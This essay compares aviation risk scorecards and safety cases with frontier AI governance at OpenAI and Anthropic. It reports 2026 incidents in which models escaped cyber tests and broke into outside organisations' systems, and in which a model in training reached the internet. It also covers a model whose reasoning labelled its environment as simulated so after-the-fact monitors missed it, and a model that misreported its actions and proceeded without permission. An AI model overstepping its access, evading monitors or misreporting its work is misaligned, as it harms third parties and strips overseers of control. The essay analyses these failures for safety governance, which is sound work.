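Under both versions, OpenAI could release a dangerous model if its safeguards were good enough. In 2023, staff had to show this by repeating the tests with the safeguards in place and getting a rating of medium or below. OpenAI later called that method flawed, and staff now assess how well each safeguard works. This probably finds weak safeguards better, but it leaves more to judgement because OpenAI has not put a number on "sufficiently minimize". As with the FAA's 2007 form, nobody can check whether the levels are well calibrated. OpenAI does estimate the probability and severity of some harms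 under a separate governance framework.

OpenAI loosened one of its two alternative criteria for the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. In 2023, a model had to find and exploit unknown flaws in all software projects. Under the 2025 wording, it has to do so only in "many hardened real-world critical systems".

OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. This has some logic, since withholding a model prevents less harm if people can get the same help elsewhere, but it also means that a careless competitor's release can lead OpenAI to lower its own requirements.

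### Who advises, decides and oversees

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

The company's leaders appoint the advisory group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group's advice. Because the members work for the person they advise, they are less independent than the risk managers at the bank Berg studied.

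The board committee is further removed, and there is some evidence that it uses its power. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. This shows that the committee can slow a release, but not whether it chose the right models to delay.

OpenAI's advisory group receives a report on every model the framework covers, even when the results are low, whereas a low result at Island Express bypasses the reviewers. If the automated test results stay below preset levels, the group can choose not to ask for slower tests by experts. A model or run outside the framework's scope needs no report.

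### Rules that centred on release

A frontier model can do damage before its release, because the developer trains it, tests it and often lets staff use it first. These are different deployment types, and the 2025 framework covered them unevenly:

| Deployment type | What the 2025 framework required |
|---|---|
| Public release | A review of every frontier model that OpenAI planned to release |
| Staff use | A review of agents that substantially advanced what AI could do, plus safeguards against misbehaviour if a model with High cyber capability was in large-scale use |
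| Training | Security controls at High, safeguards at Critical, and a review partway through if OpenAI forecast a severe risk |
| Test runs | No separate entry |

OpenAI treated tests as a way to measure risk, but running them also carries risk. Under its framework, staff were to test a version of the model that hardly ever refused, and give it the best available tools, to find out what the model could do for a determined attacker. That version can be more dangerous than the one the public gets.

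OpenAI's Preparedness Framework recognized the main hazard in its entry for High cyber capability, which warned that a model able to get around isolation and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. But the framework required safeguards against a misbehaving model only for large-scale use by staff. This gap resembles Orbic Air's exemption for positioning flights.

### July 2026

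In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test of their cyber capabilities and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had run the test without the safeguards it uses for released models, to measure the models' maximum capabilities (OpenAI, 2026).

One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. Another was a more capable research prototype that the company never intended to release, so it would never have undergone a release review. OpenAI later tested its released models' safeguards from that time and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. If that is right, the framework worked for public releases but left the test without adequate safeguards.

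On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its outside testing partners had also found cases in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for long periods. When a limited group of employees used it, it misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access.

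In Kane's terms, this was a failure of generalisation, because short tasks are weak evidence of how a model behaves when it keeps trying for days. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a company also has to start with limited use and be able to stop it.

### August 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Astra was not involved in the July incident. OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

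Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged the gap in coverage. The company had concentrated its monitoring on staff use and its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every training or other run in which models used tools. For models at least as capable as Sol, it now requires monitoring of all tests and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that involve tools.

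OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the runs it covers. If monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The default in doubtful cases is therefore to pause, whereas many of the flight forms set no default.

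OpenAI also promised to revise its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In 2025, the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it announced this revision after it could no longer rule out Critical.

### The case that the threshold worked

A more favourable reading of August is that a written threshold worked as intended, because OpenAI gave up time in a race with its competitors to follow a rule it had written before it knew which model would trigger it. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused parts of AI development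 over safety, and that its policy had committed it to pausing at the Critical threshold.

OpenAI also treated a threshold as crossed when it could not rule out a crossing, whereas the Canadian form gives unknown answers the fewest points. It had taken a similar approach to the lower threshold in December 2025, when it was planning as though new models could pose a high risk (Coulton, 2025, in *OpenAI*). This makes sense when missing a dangerous model would do far more harm than pausing unnecessarily.

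OpenAI's own tests supported the precaution. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

The threshold's own effect is harder to judge. OpenAI has said the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident, but it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level. OpenAI announced stricter controls on the same day as the finding and let work that met them continue, so the stop was also partial.

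The July test needed better isolation and monitoring for models below the Critical level. OpenAI had rated Sol only High, and it never designated the prototype Critical. A more sensitive Critical threshold would not have filled this gap either.

### From a crossing to a release

OpenAI restarted its largest paused run on 28 August. On 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, it judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, although only selected testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first.

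Some of the evidence concerned people trying to misuse the model, and some concerned the model acting without permission:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful cyber requests designed to get past its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to reach forbidden targets in a test based on the July incident | 56% | 0% |

The improvement is large, but a refusal rate of 91.5% would be weak protection by itself. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 would have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.915^20) of getting past the refusals at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including software that blocks dangerous requests and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts. The decision to release Astra therefore depended on how well several safeguards worked together, while the capability level determined only that they were needed.

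The result on forbidden targets has a different limit. OpenAI wrote that test in response to what happened in July, so the result shows that Astra avoids a known failure under test conditions. It is weaker evidence that Astra would avoid an unfamiliar one.

### Separate reviews for research, staff use and release

Another incident tested the new monitoring on 20 September, when a model in training gained limited access to the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Monitors flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then suspended training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

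If the August rule covered this kind of alert, the teams took far longer than the 30 minutes it allowed. OpenAI has since built a central system that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That removes a technical delay, but most of the delay in September seems to have come before anyone gave the order.

In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, the company divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next:

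| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no live internet during frontier training | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, internal messages, source code and company systems | The model's own good behaviour, software that blocks dangerous actions, and monitoring |
| Release | Many more users, tasks and environments | Good behaviour, blocking software and investigations after the event |

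Before staff can use a model outside an isolated environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect when it doesn't. One test replays records of real coding work by employees. Before release, the company runs more safety tests and publishes the results, and it brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

The November document reverses the older assumption that release most needs control. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI is strict about research partly because the models have not finished their safety training, they take huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually, and researchers sometimes use them on a scale that the public never would. OpenAI's example is a team of 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

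The rules now fit the types of deployment much better, because a good result at one stage no longer counts as permission for the next, and each stage has protections suited to what the model can reach. OpenAI reports that it has held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when more time was needed to meet the company's standards. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposed structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

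Sign-off is still the vaguest part. OpenAI writes that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions at each stage, which does not commit OpenAI to asking the group every time.

Developers other than OpenAI face the same shift. The British government's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* describes reports that some unreleased models are far more capable than public ones, and that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are debating whether to release the strongest. If a company keeps its most dangerous model in-house, a review conducted only before release will not cover it.

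### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic found a similar gap in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner had built all the tests, which were supposed to be simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic had also turned off the cyber safeguards that its released models have.

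One of the two failures of coverage was in the tests Anthropic used to judge how its models behave. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted scope, so its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

The second was a lack of supervision during test runs. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had put great effort into securing its training and its employees' use of Claude. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) concedes that this work "missed" evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally it only had software review a sample of the records afterwards. For protection, it had relied largely on the test environment being configured correctly.

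Both administrative errors and the models' behaviour contributed to the failures. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. These conclusions can be compatible, because a sealed environment would have kept the misbehaviour from doing damage.

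### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic suspended outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own. Anthropic resumed them with new requirements for its partners:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the partner checks this before every evaluation.
- The partner confirms that the task has a solution, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for one outside the permitted area.
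- The instructions tell the model what it must not access, instead of merely telling it that it has no access.
- A monitor watches throughout, and ends the run and alerts a person if the model goes beyond the permitted scope.

Three of these would be hard stops on a preflight form. An open connection or an impossible task should prevent a test from starting, even if the other preparations are good, and leaving the permitted area should end the test.

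Anthropic also added tests based on the incidents. In a simulation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model Anthropic was most worried about, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these results predict behaviour outside a simulation.

The company then checked whether its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors reliably detected the behaviour. One kind of monitor that reads records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Preflight forms have the same weakness when they rely on the pilot's own account.

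Anthropic could also search the records of runs where nothing went wrong, which crash investigators could not do. Its first search covered about 141,000 records and missed an incident from January. A second, broader search covered about 481 million records, found the same four incidents and turned up no others as serious. Software did nearly all the reading and may have missed something, but few operators in any field have checked so many uneventful runs.

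### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In a list of criticisms reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin says the third version abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it cannot provide enough assurance about risk. He also objects that a separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use of models.

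The policy still has thresholds, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to those for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. It also describes a review held before staff begin to use a model. The company makes eight main claims about the risk that a model misbehaves when the stakes are high, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misbehaviour is low. A reader can dispute each claim separately, which is harder to do with a level. But making an argument that risk is low doesn't commit a company to stop if the argument fails.

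Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down without such a commitment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said no incident had prompted the delay. He also proposed a law that would require companies to assess the risks before training a frontier model or letting staff use it, and would let regulators block either step.

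The delay is evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up time for safety. It is weaker evidence about the policy, because Anthropic could also choose not to wait. A fixed commitment would let outsiders tell when Anthropic had broken it.

### Low risk and a crossed threshold

METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, has reviewed two sections of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misbehaving models was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its success in training the models to behave well.

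This makes the reassurance temporary. A model that is safe because it is weak will not stay safe as its abilities grow, as it might with good safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR described its review as relatively lightweight and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and none of them altered a conclusion.

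METR's second review covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research too quickly for people to manage, and METR had far more access for it than for the first. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

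These two findings are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. They show that a threshold is different from a level of risk, and that people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold defined in words. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, summarises METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read METR's findings alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the models appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

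The answer depends on the burden of proof. If Anthropic must be convinced that a model has crossed the threshold, a range that wide allows it to wait. Under the rule OpenAI applied to Astra in August, a plausible crossing would have been enough.

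## How a scorecard can be revalidated, restricted or replaced

An organisation that wants to use its scorecard for a new deployment type can correct the scorecard's numbers, limit the decisions it is used to make, or write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Correcting the numbers requires records of harm, and a new deployment type usually has few.

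### Four statistical repairs

Suppose that the invented helicopter company, whose form has no item for ridge landings, has made 2,000 ridge flights. The form's totals implied 5 mishaps, but there were 22. The simplest repair is to shift the baseline by adding the same amount to the log-odds of every ridge flight. When mishaps are rare, that amount is close to the logarithm of actual mishaps divided by predicted ones:

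ln(22/5) = 1.48

Each point on the form is worth 0.3, so a ridge flight needs about 5 extra points. With 22 mishaps, the 95% range for this correction is about 3 to 6 points. After the first 360 flights, with perhaps 4 mishaps where the form predicted 0.9, the range would have been less than 1 to about 8 points.

The company can also rescale the points by re-estimating how much each one adds to the risk. Suppose the records show that each point adds 0.2 to the log-odds instead of 0.3, and the formula becomes −8 + 0.2 × points. A flight with 20 points still has a 1.8% risk, but the risk for one with 5 points rises from 0.02% to 0.09%. The cut-off for a 0.41% risk drops from 15 to 12.

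Shifting or rescaling the scores leaves the flights in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination. On a form with one cut-off, it only moves the cut-off.

Refitting the weights can change the order, because the company estimates each item's effect again. If an empty helicopter turned out to be safer on a ridge, refitting would correct the points for flying empty. Refitting requires data on far more mishaps, and with too little data the new weights may be worse than the old ones. A sensible compromise is to refit only the weights that the company has reason to doubt.

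| Repair | What the company estimates | What it can mend | What it cannot mend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the baseline | One number | Risk that is higher or lower by the same factor on every flight | The order of the flights |
| Rescale the points | Two numbers | Risk that rises too steeply or too gently with the score | The order of the flights |
| Refit the weights | One number per item, plus the baseline | An item whose effect has changed | A hazard with no item |
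| Add items | The same, plus one number per new item | A hazard that the form left out | A hazard that nobody recorded |

Adding items usually takes the most data, because old forms don't show which flights had the new hazard. Ridge landings are an exception, because the flight log already shows where each helicopter landed. The company can add a ridge item by estimating one number from the log, or by asking its pilots to set the points by judgement. Leaving the item out gives it a weight of zero, so a rough guess of 3 or 4 points would be an improvement.

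Simple repairs achieve much of the possible improvement. In the cardiology tests by Gulati and colleagues, correcting the baseline and the scale reduced the number of harmful models almost as much as re-estimating every weight. New items don't guarantee a good score. The purpose-built valve score ranked patients little better than the surgical score it was meant to improve on.

### How much a clean record proves

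If there have been no mishaps, the company cannot estimate a correction, but it can calculate an upper bound on the risk. If each flight independently has a risk p of a mishap, the chance of n flights without one is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The helicopter company's limit is 0.41%, or 1 mishap in 246 flights. To show that the mishap rate on ridge flights is below this limit, the company needs about 3 × 246, or 740, flights without a mishap. If there is one mishap, it needs about 1,170 flights, and if there are two, about 1,550.

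Even a safe operation will often fail this test. If the true risk were 0.2%, about half the limit, the chance of completing 740 flights without a mishap would be 23%. With a limit of 1 crash in 10,000 flights, the company would need 30,000 flights without a crash. An operator making 1,200 flights every 90 days, roughly Survival Flight's estimated rate, would take more than six years to complete them.

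The bound also applies only to flights like the ones in the record. If the chief pilot makes the first 740 ridge landings in good weather, they prove little about a new pilot's landings in winter.

A refund agent that handles 2,000 cases a week would complete 740 in under three days, but its cases may not be independent. Somebody who finds a sentence that tricks the agent into paying will use it again, and the department can't estimate how often that will happen from a clean record the week before. The department also has to check the refunds, since otherwise it would count unnoticed errors as successes.

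### The National Guard's worksheets

Large military fleets have more accidents to learn from than a charter company does. *National Guard Helicopters* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, covers 298 non-combat helicopter accidents that Army and Air National Guard units reported from fiscal years 2012 to 2021. About 45 were serious, and 28 Guard members died.

The auditors met officials from three Army and two Air Guard locations. They chose places that together flew every type of helicopter in the study, had maintenance and headquarters staff on site, and had the most serious accidents between 2017 and 2021. The sample therefore cannot show how typical the problems were. Units with recent deaths may have maintained their worksheets better than others, or they may have been badly run even before the deaths.

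Army and Air Force guidance calls for units to evaluate continuously how they manage risk, but they reviewed their worksheets only occasionally, for example after an accident. After investigators named a crew's mix of experience as a contributing factor in an accident, one unit changed its worksheet to take better account of it. Experience was a factor in 7 of the 26 accident narratives that GAO analysed, so a routine review might have prompted the change sooner.

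The Army could not supply narratives for another 14 of the Army National Guard's 40 most serious accidents because the database entries were blank. Without good records of what went wrong, nobody can tell which items are missing from a worksheet.

The Army Guard had 173 accidents in the three most serious classes. At the earlier ratio of 18 bad outcomes per item, that is enough to fit about nine items, provided that the Guard also kept worksheets from uneventful flights. The 40 most serious accidents alone would be enough for only two items. The other 133 were in the least serious of the three classes, which a national commission on military aviation safety saw as a possible early indicator of worse accidents. Including them gives four times as much data, but it assumes that the same hazards cause minor and fatal accidents.

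At the time of the audit, the Army had a standard worksheet, to which units could add local hazards such as airspace restrictions. Each Air Guard squadron had its own worksheet, though the contents were similar. Air Force officials had mixed views on adopting a common form because their aircraft and missions vary so much. Their concern is reasonable, since an item can mean different things in different missions, but a shared form lets units pool their records so they can recalibrate sooner. The Army's mix of common and local items seems a good compromise.

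Army procedures from April 2025 apply the standard worksheet to all parts of the Army. Key aviation and safety staff must review it within 90 days of a change of command, then every year. The Air Guard added a yearly review to its inspection checklist in October 2023. GAO has closed both recommendations as implemented. The written procedures it accepted as evidence from the Army require a review of the worksheet, but they don't show that anyone compares scores with accidents. The reviewers may also be short of time. Safety officers told GAO that their job was typically part-time, and the Army does not expect to finish its study of staffing levels until September 2028.

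### A legal duty to check

A court can require an organisation to find out whether its scores work for a particular group. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner serving life sentences, challenged five tools that the Canadian prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The tools' designers had developed and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. The results could affect a prisoner's security level and chances of parole.

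Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about offenders is as accurate as possible. The Supreme Court held that this duty covers the results of risk tools as well as facts such as a prisoner's convictions. The service had known for years of concerns that the tools might be less accurate for Indigenous offenders, but it kept using them without doing the research to find out whether they were. The majority ruled that this breached the duty.

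To keep using the tools, the service had at least to research whether they worked differently for Indigenous offenders, and what it had to do next would depend on the results. The judgment did not require it to stop using the tools or to build separate ones for these offenders. The Court did not find that the tools overstated anyone's risk, and it rejected Ewert's claims under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

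The Court was interpreting one statute about prisoners, so the ruling places no duty on a charter company, but its reasoning is a sensible standard for anyone who borrows a scorecard. An organisation that has good reason to doubt a score for some group, and could investigate, should not keep using the score as though the doubt had been resolved. A prison service is better placed to investigate than most, because many released prisoners reoffend and it can compare their scores with what they did.

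### Scope statements and "cannot be scored"

Until an organisation has the data to correct a scorecard, it can restrict the scorecard's use to the deployment types listed in a written statement of scope. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk process to covered models the company has released, and "in some cases" to those it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. That qualification makes it hard for an outsider to tell which internal uses are covered.

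Even a clearly defined scope can leave flights unscored, as happened when Orbic Air exempted positioning flights from its form. An operation outside the scope therefore needs to be marked "cannot be scored" and sent to the most senior approver, as if it had the highest possible total. The same should happen if the crew cannot answer an important question.

Nobody appears to have tested whether scope statements or a "cannot be scored" result reduce accidents. The closest evidence is Berg's finding that reviews by risk managers reduced loan defaults. However, those loans had scores, and the managers' independence may have mattered more than their seniority.

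US government guidance from October 2026 takes a similar approach. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, it advises developers of highly capable AI agents to start or resume a training run, test or deployment only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. The guidance is voluntary and too new to have a track record.

An executive who receives too many unscored cases might start approving them unread. AgentStripes left 12 of 30 agents without a level, and at that rate the executive would receive 40% of all cases. Pilots who want to avoid the executive could also describe a ridge flight as an ordinary charter. It would be safer to take the deployment type from the booking or, for an AI agent, from a list of its permissions.

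### Hard stops and re-scoring

A hard stop is useful for a new deployment type because it doesn't require a calibrated total score. OpenAI used one after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a job could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI later restored a more limited way to run code and assessed individual jobs before letting them resume.

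Whether a job stopped depended on what its model could access, however well the model had scored on other tests. This caused considerable disruption, and in mid-August a significant number of jobs involving Astra, OpenAI's most closely controlled model, were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

The benefit of the restrictions is harder to establish because there was no comparison group. They may well have prevented some incidents, but they did not prevent the one in September, in which an agent found a gap in them and queried a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

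Hard stops in aviation depend on people obeying them. Orbic Air's broken radar altimeter should have grounded the helicopter, but the flight went ahead. In the National Guard audit, failure to follow training procedures contributed to more than half of the accidents whose narratives the auditors read. A stop enforced by software, such as one that withholds a password from an agent, is harder to ignore than a line on a form.

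Re-scoring deals with changes after approval. The Army's yearly review would be too slow for an AI agent, which can gain access to a payment system in an afternoon. Automatically cancelling the old score whenever the agent's tools or permissions change would work better. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes a similar EU obligation for OpenAI, which requires updates if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk.

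No study seems to have measured how many incidents re-scoring prevents. Bousetouane's experiments give some support to re-scoring after a change, since changing an agent's instructions and context affected how often it failed. But re-scoring achieves little if no question on the form covers the change. In the Canadian example, the department scored its refund agent again and got the same level as before.

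### Staged release

An organisation can also start a new deployment type on a small scale and expand it if the results are good. Limits on each stage cap the possible loss while the organisation collects data. If a refund agent may handle 740 cases in its first stage and pay at most $50 in each, the organisation cannot lose more than $37,000 in refunds. If a careful check of the 740 cases finds no wrong payments, the error rate is probably below 0.41%, and the organisation can decide whether that is low enough to expand.

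The best evidence for extending use in stages comes from heart valves implanted by catheter, which researchers tested in progressively healthier patients. Each trial provided evidence that a score could not, although low-risk patients later treated in ordinary hospitals did worse than those in the trials.

For AI agents, there are individual cases but no trials. OpenAI found new kinds of misbehaviour when it gave a long-running model to a limited group of employees, and its stage reviews are meant to find such problems before a wider release. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to the report quoted by thezvi, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission. This shows that a developer can still stop a model at a late stage, but not how many problems go undetected.

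Stages with few cases are unlikely to reveal rare disasters. An attack that succeeds once in 100,000 cases would probably still be undiscovered after 740 cases without an attack. The limits on what the agent can pay or change have to protect against disasters this rare.

### How a safety case works

A safety case replaces a scorecard's total with an argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses a British military definition that requires the case to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for charter flights therefore does not cover ridge landings.

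The writer starts with a claim, identifies the hazards that could make it false, and argues that each one is under control. Evidence supports each argument, and a named person accepts the risk that is left. Here is one branch of a case for the refund agent:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent can issue refunds of up to $50 at an acceptable risk |
| Hazard | A letter contains hidden instructions to pay a stranger |
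| Argument | The agent can pay only the account already on file, so the instructions cannot redirect the money |
| Evidence | The permission settings, and tests in which people tried to make it pay another account |
| Remaining risk | A customer tricks the agent into an undeserved refund of up to $50 |
| Owner | The head of the refund programme |

If the department later lets the agent change bank details, the argument clearly fails, whereas the Canadian form's score would hardly change. Good answers elsewhere also cannot make up for an uncontrolled hazard. Feakins and colleagues stress that the argument must be written out. They criticise a published template that puts evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence supports the claim.

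British regulators often judge whether the remaining risk is "as low as reasonably practicable". The owner can stop adding protections when the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The B/L rule, by contrast, gives a company no reason to make a flight safer once the risk is below the cut-off.

### The record in other industries

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries adopted them, including offshore oil, rail and military aviation. Safety cases are now accepted practice, but Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies that found a lack of evidence that they work as a tool for regulators. Some of these industries have good safety records, but they also have inspectors, engineering standards and decades of experience, so it is hard to isolate the effect of safety cases.

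The best-known failure involved the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel touched a hot pipe on a Nimrod over Afghanistan, and the fire killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a completed safety case. *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, said the case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000 (quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books).

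Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recounts how the Nimrod safety case missed the danger. The manufacturers wrote it without involving the crews and engineers who worked on the aircraft, few of whom knew it existed. It did not properly resolve 40% of the risks, including the one that proved fatal, and did not address the lack of a fire suppression system where fuel and hot pipes were close together. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

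The people involved widely assumed that the RAF's Nimrod aircraft were safe because they had flown for 30 years. They were wrong to rely on that clean record because conditions had changed. By 2006 the aircraft were older and harder to maintain, and the RAF had been using them more heavily.

### Arguing towards a fixed conclusion

Haddon-Cave called many military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, because they were written to argue that an aircraft was safe rather than to find out what might make it unsafe. The format encourages this by putting the conclusion first. A scorecard can at least produce a high-risk total, whereas someone told to write a safety case knows what answer the client wants.

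Haddon-Cave nevertheless considers safety cases invaluable when used properly. He recommended calling them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the services write them with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Feakins and colleagues reply that the British defence ministry has since reviewed and rejected risk cases. A new name would probably matter less than assigning someone to challenge the argument. The safety engineer Tim Kelly, whom Haddon-Cave cites, warned that the skill to do this is too often missing.

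The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has also objected that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues think this objection applies to cases that a developer writes only at the end of development. They compare AI with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development as well as the tests they pass before use. The comparison is limited because engineers can explain what each part of an engine does, and nobody can yet do that for a frontier model.

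### OpenAI's safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases on 28 September 2026, and by November it said it had introduced them. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make one as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

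The guidelines cover how OpenAI trains, contains and monitors models, and how it investigates misbehaviour. Staff have to record dissent, including by imagining that the run has gone wrong and explaining why. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must approve. Requiring dissent directly addresses the criticism about fixed conclusions, if people can dissent without harming their careers.

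thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and worries about relying on a list of risks at all. A safety case can omit a hazard just as a form can, as the Nimrod's did.

The September guidelines are also narrow, applying only to reinforcement learning and not to use by staff or the public, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In March, Feakins and colleagues had made the opposite complaint, that most proposed safety cases for AI concentrated on deployment. They want one argument that covers a system's whole life, because decisions in training affect the risks in use.

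In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, which are described in thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while staff were using them.
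- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo can report that a claim fails, which an author inside OpenAI might hesitate to do. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi points out that the assessors have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

### What a safety case costs

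The Island Express pilot completed his risk form in two minutes, while the Nimrod's safety case took years. A second safety case, produced after the Nimrod crash, cost over £3 million in consultancy fees, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. That sum covers a whole fleet, so it is not directly comparable with the cost of scoring one flight. If a company with 500 flights a year spent £400,000 on a safety case and used it for ten years, it would pay £80 per flight, plus the cost of keeping it up to date.

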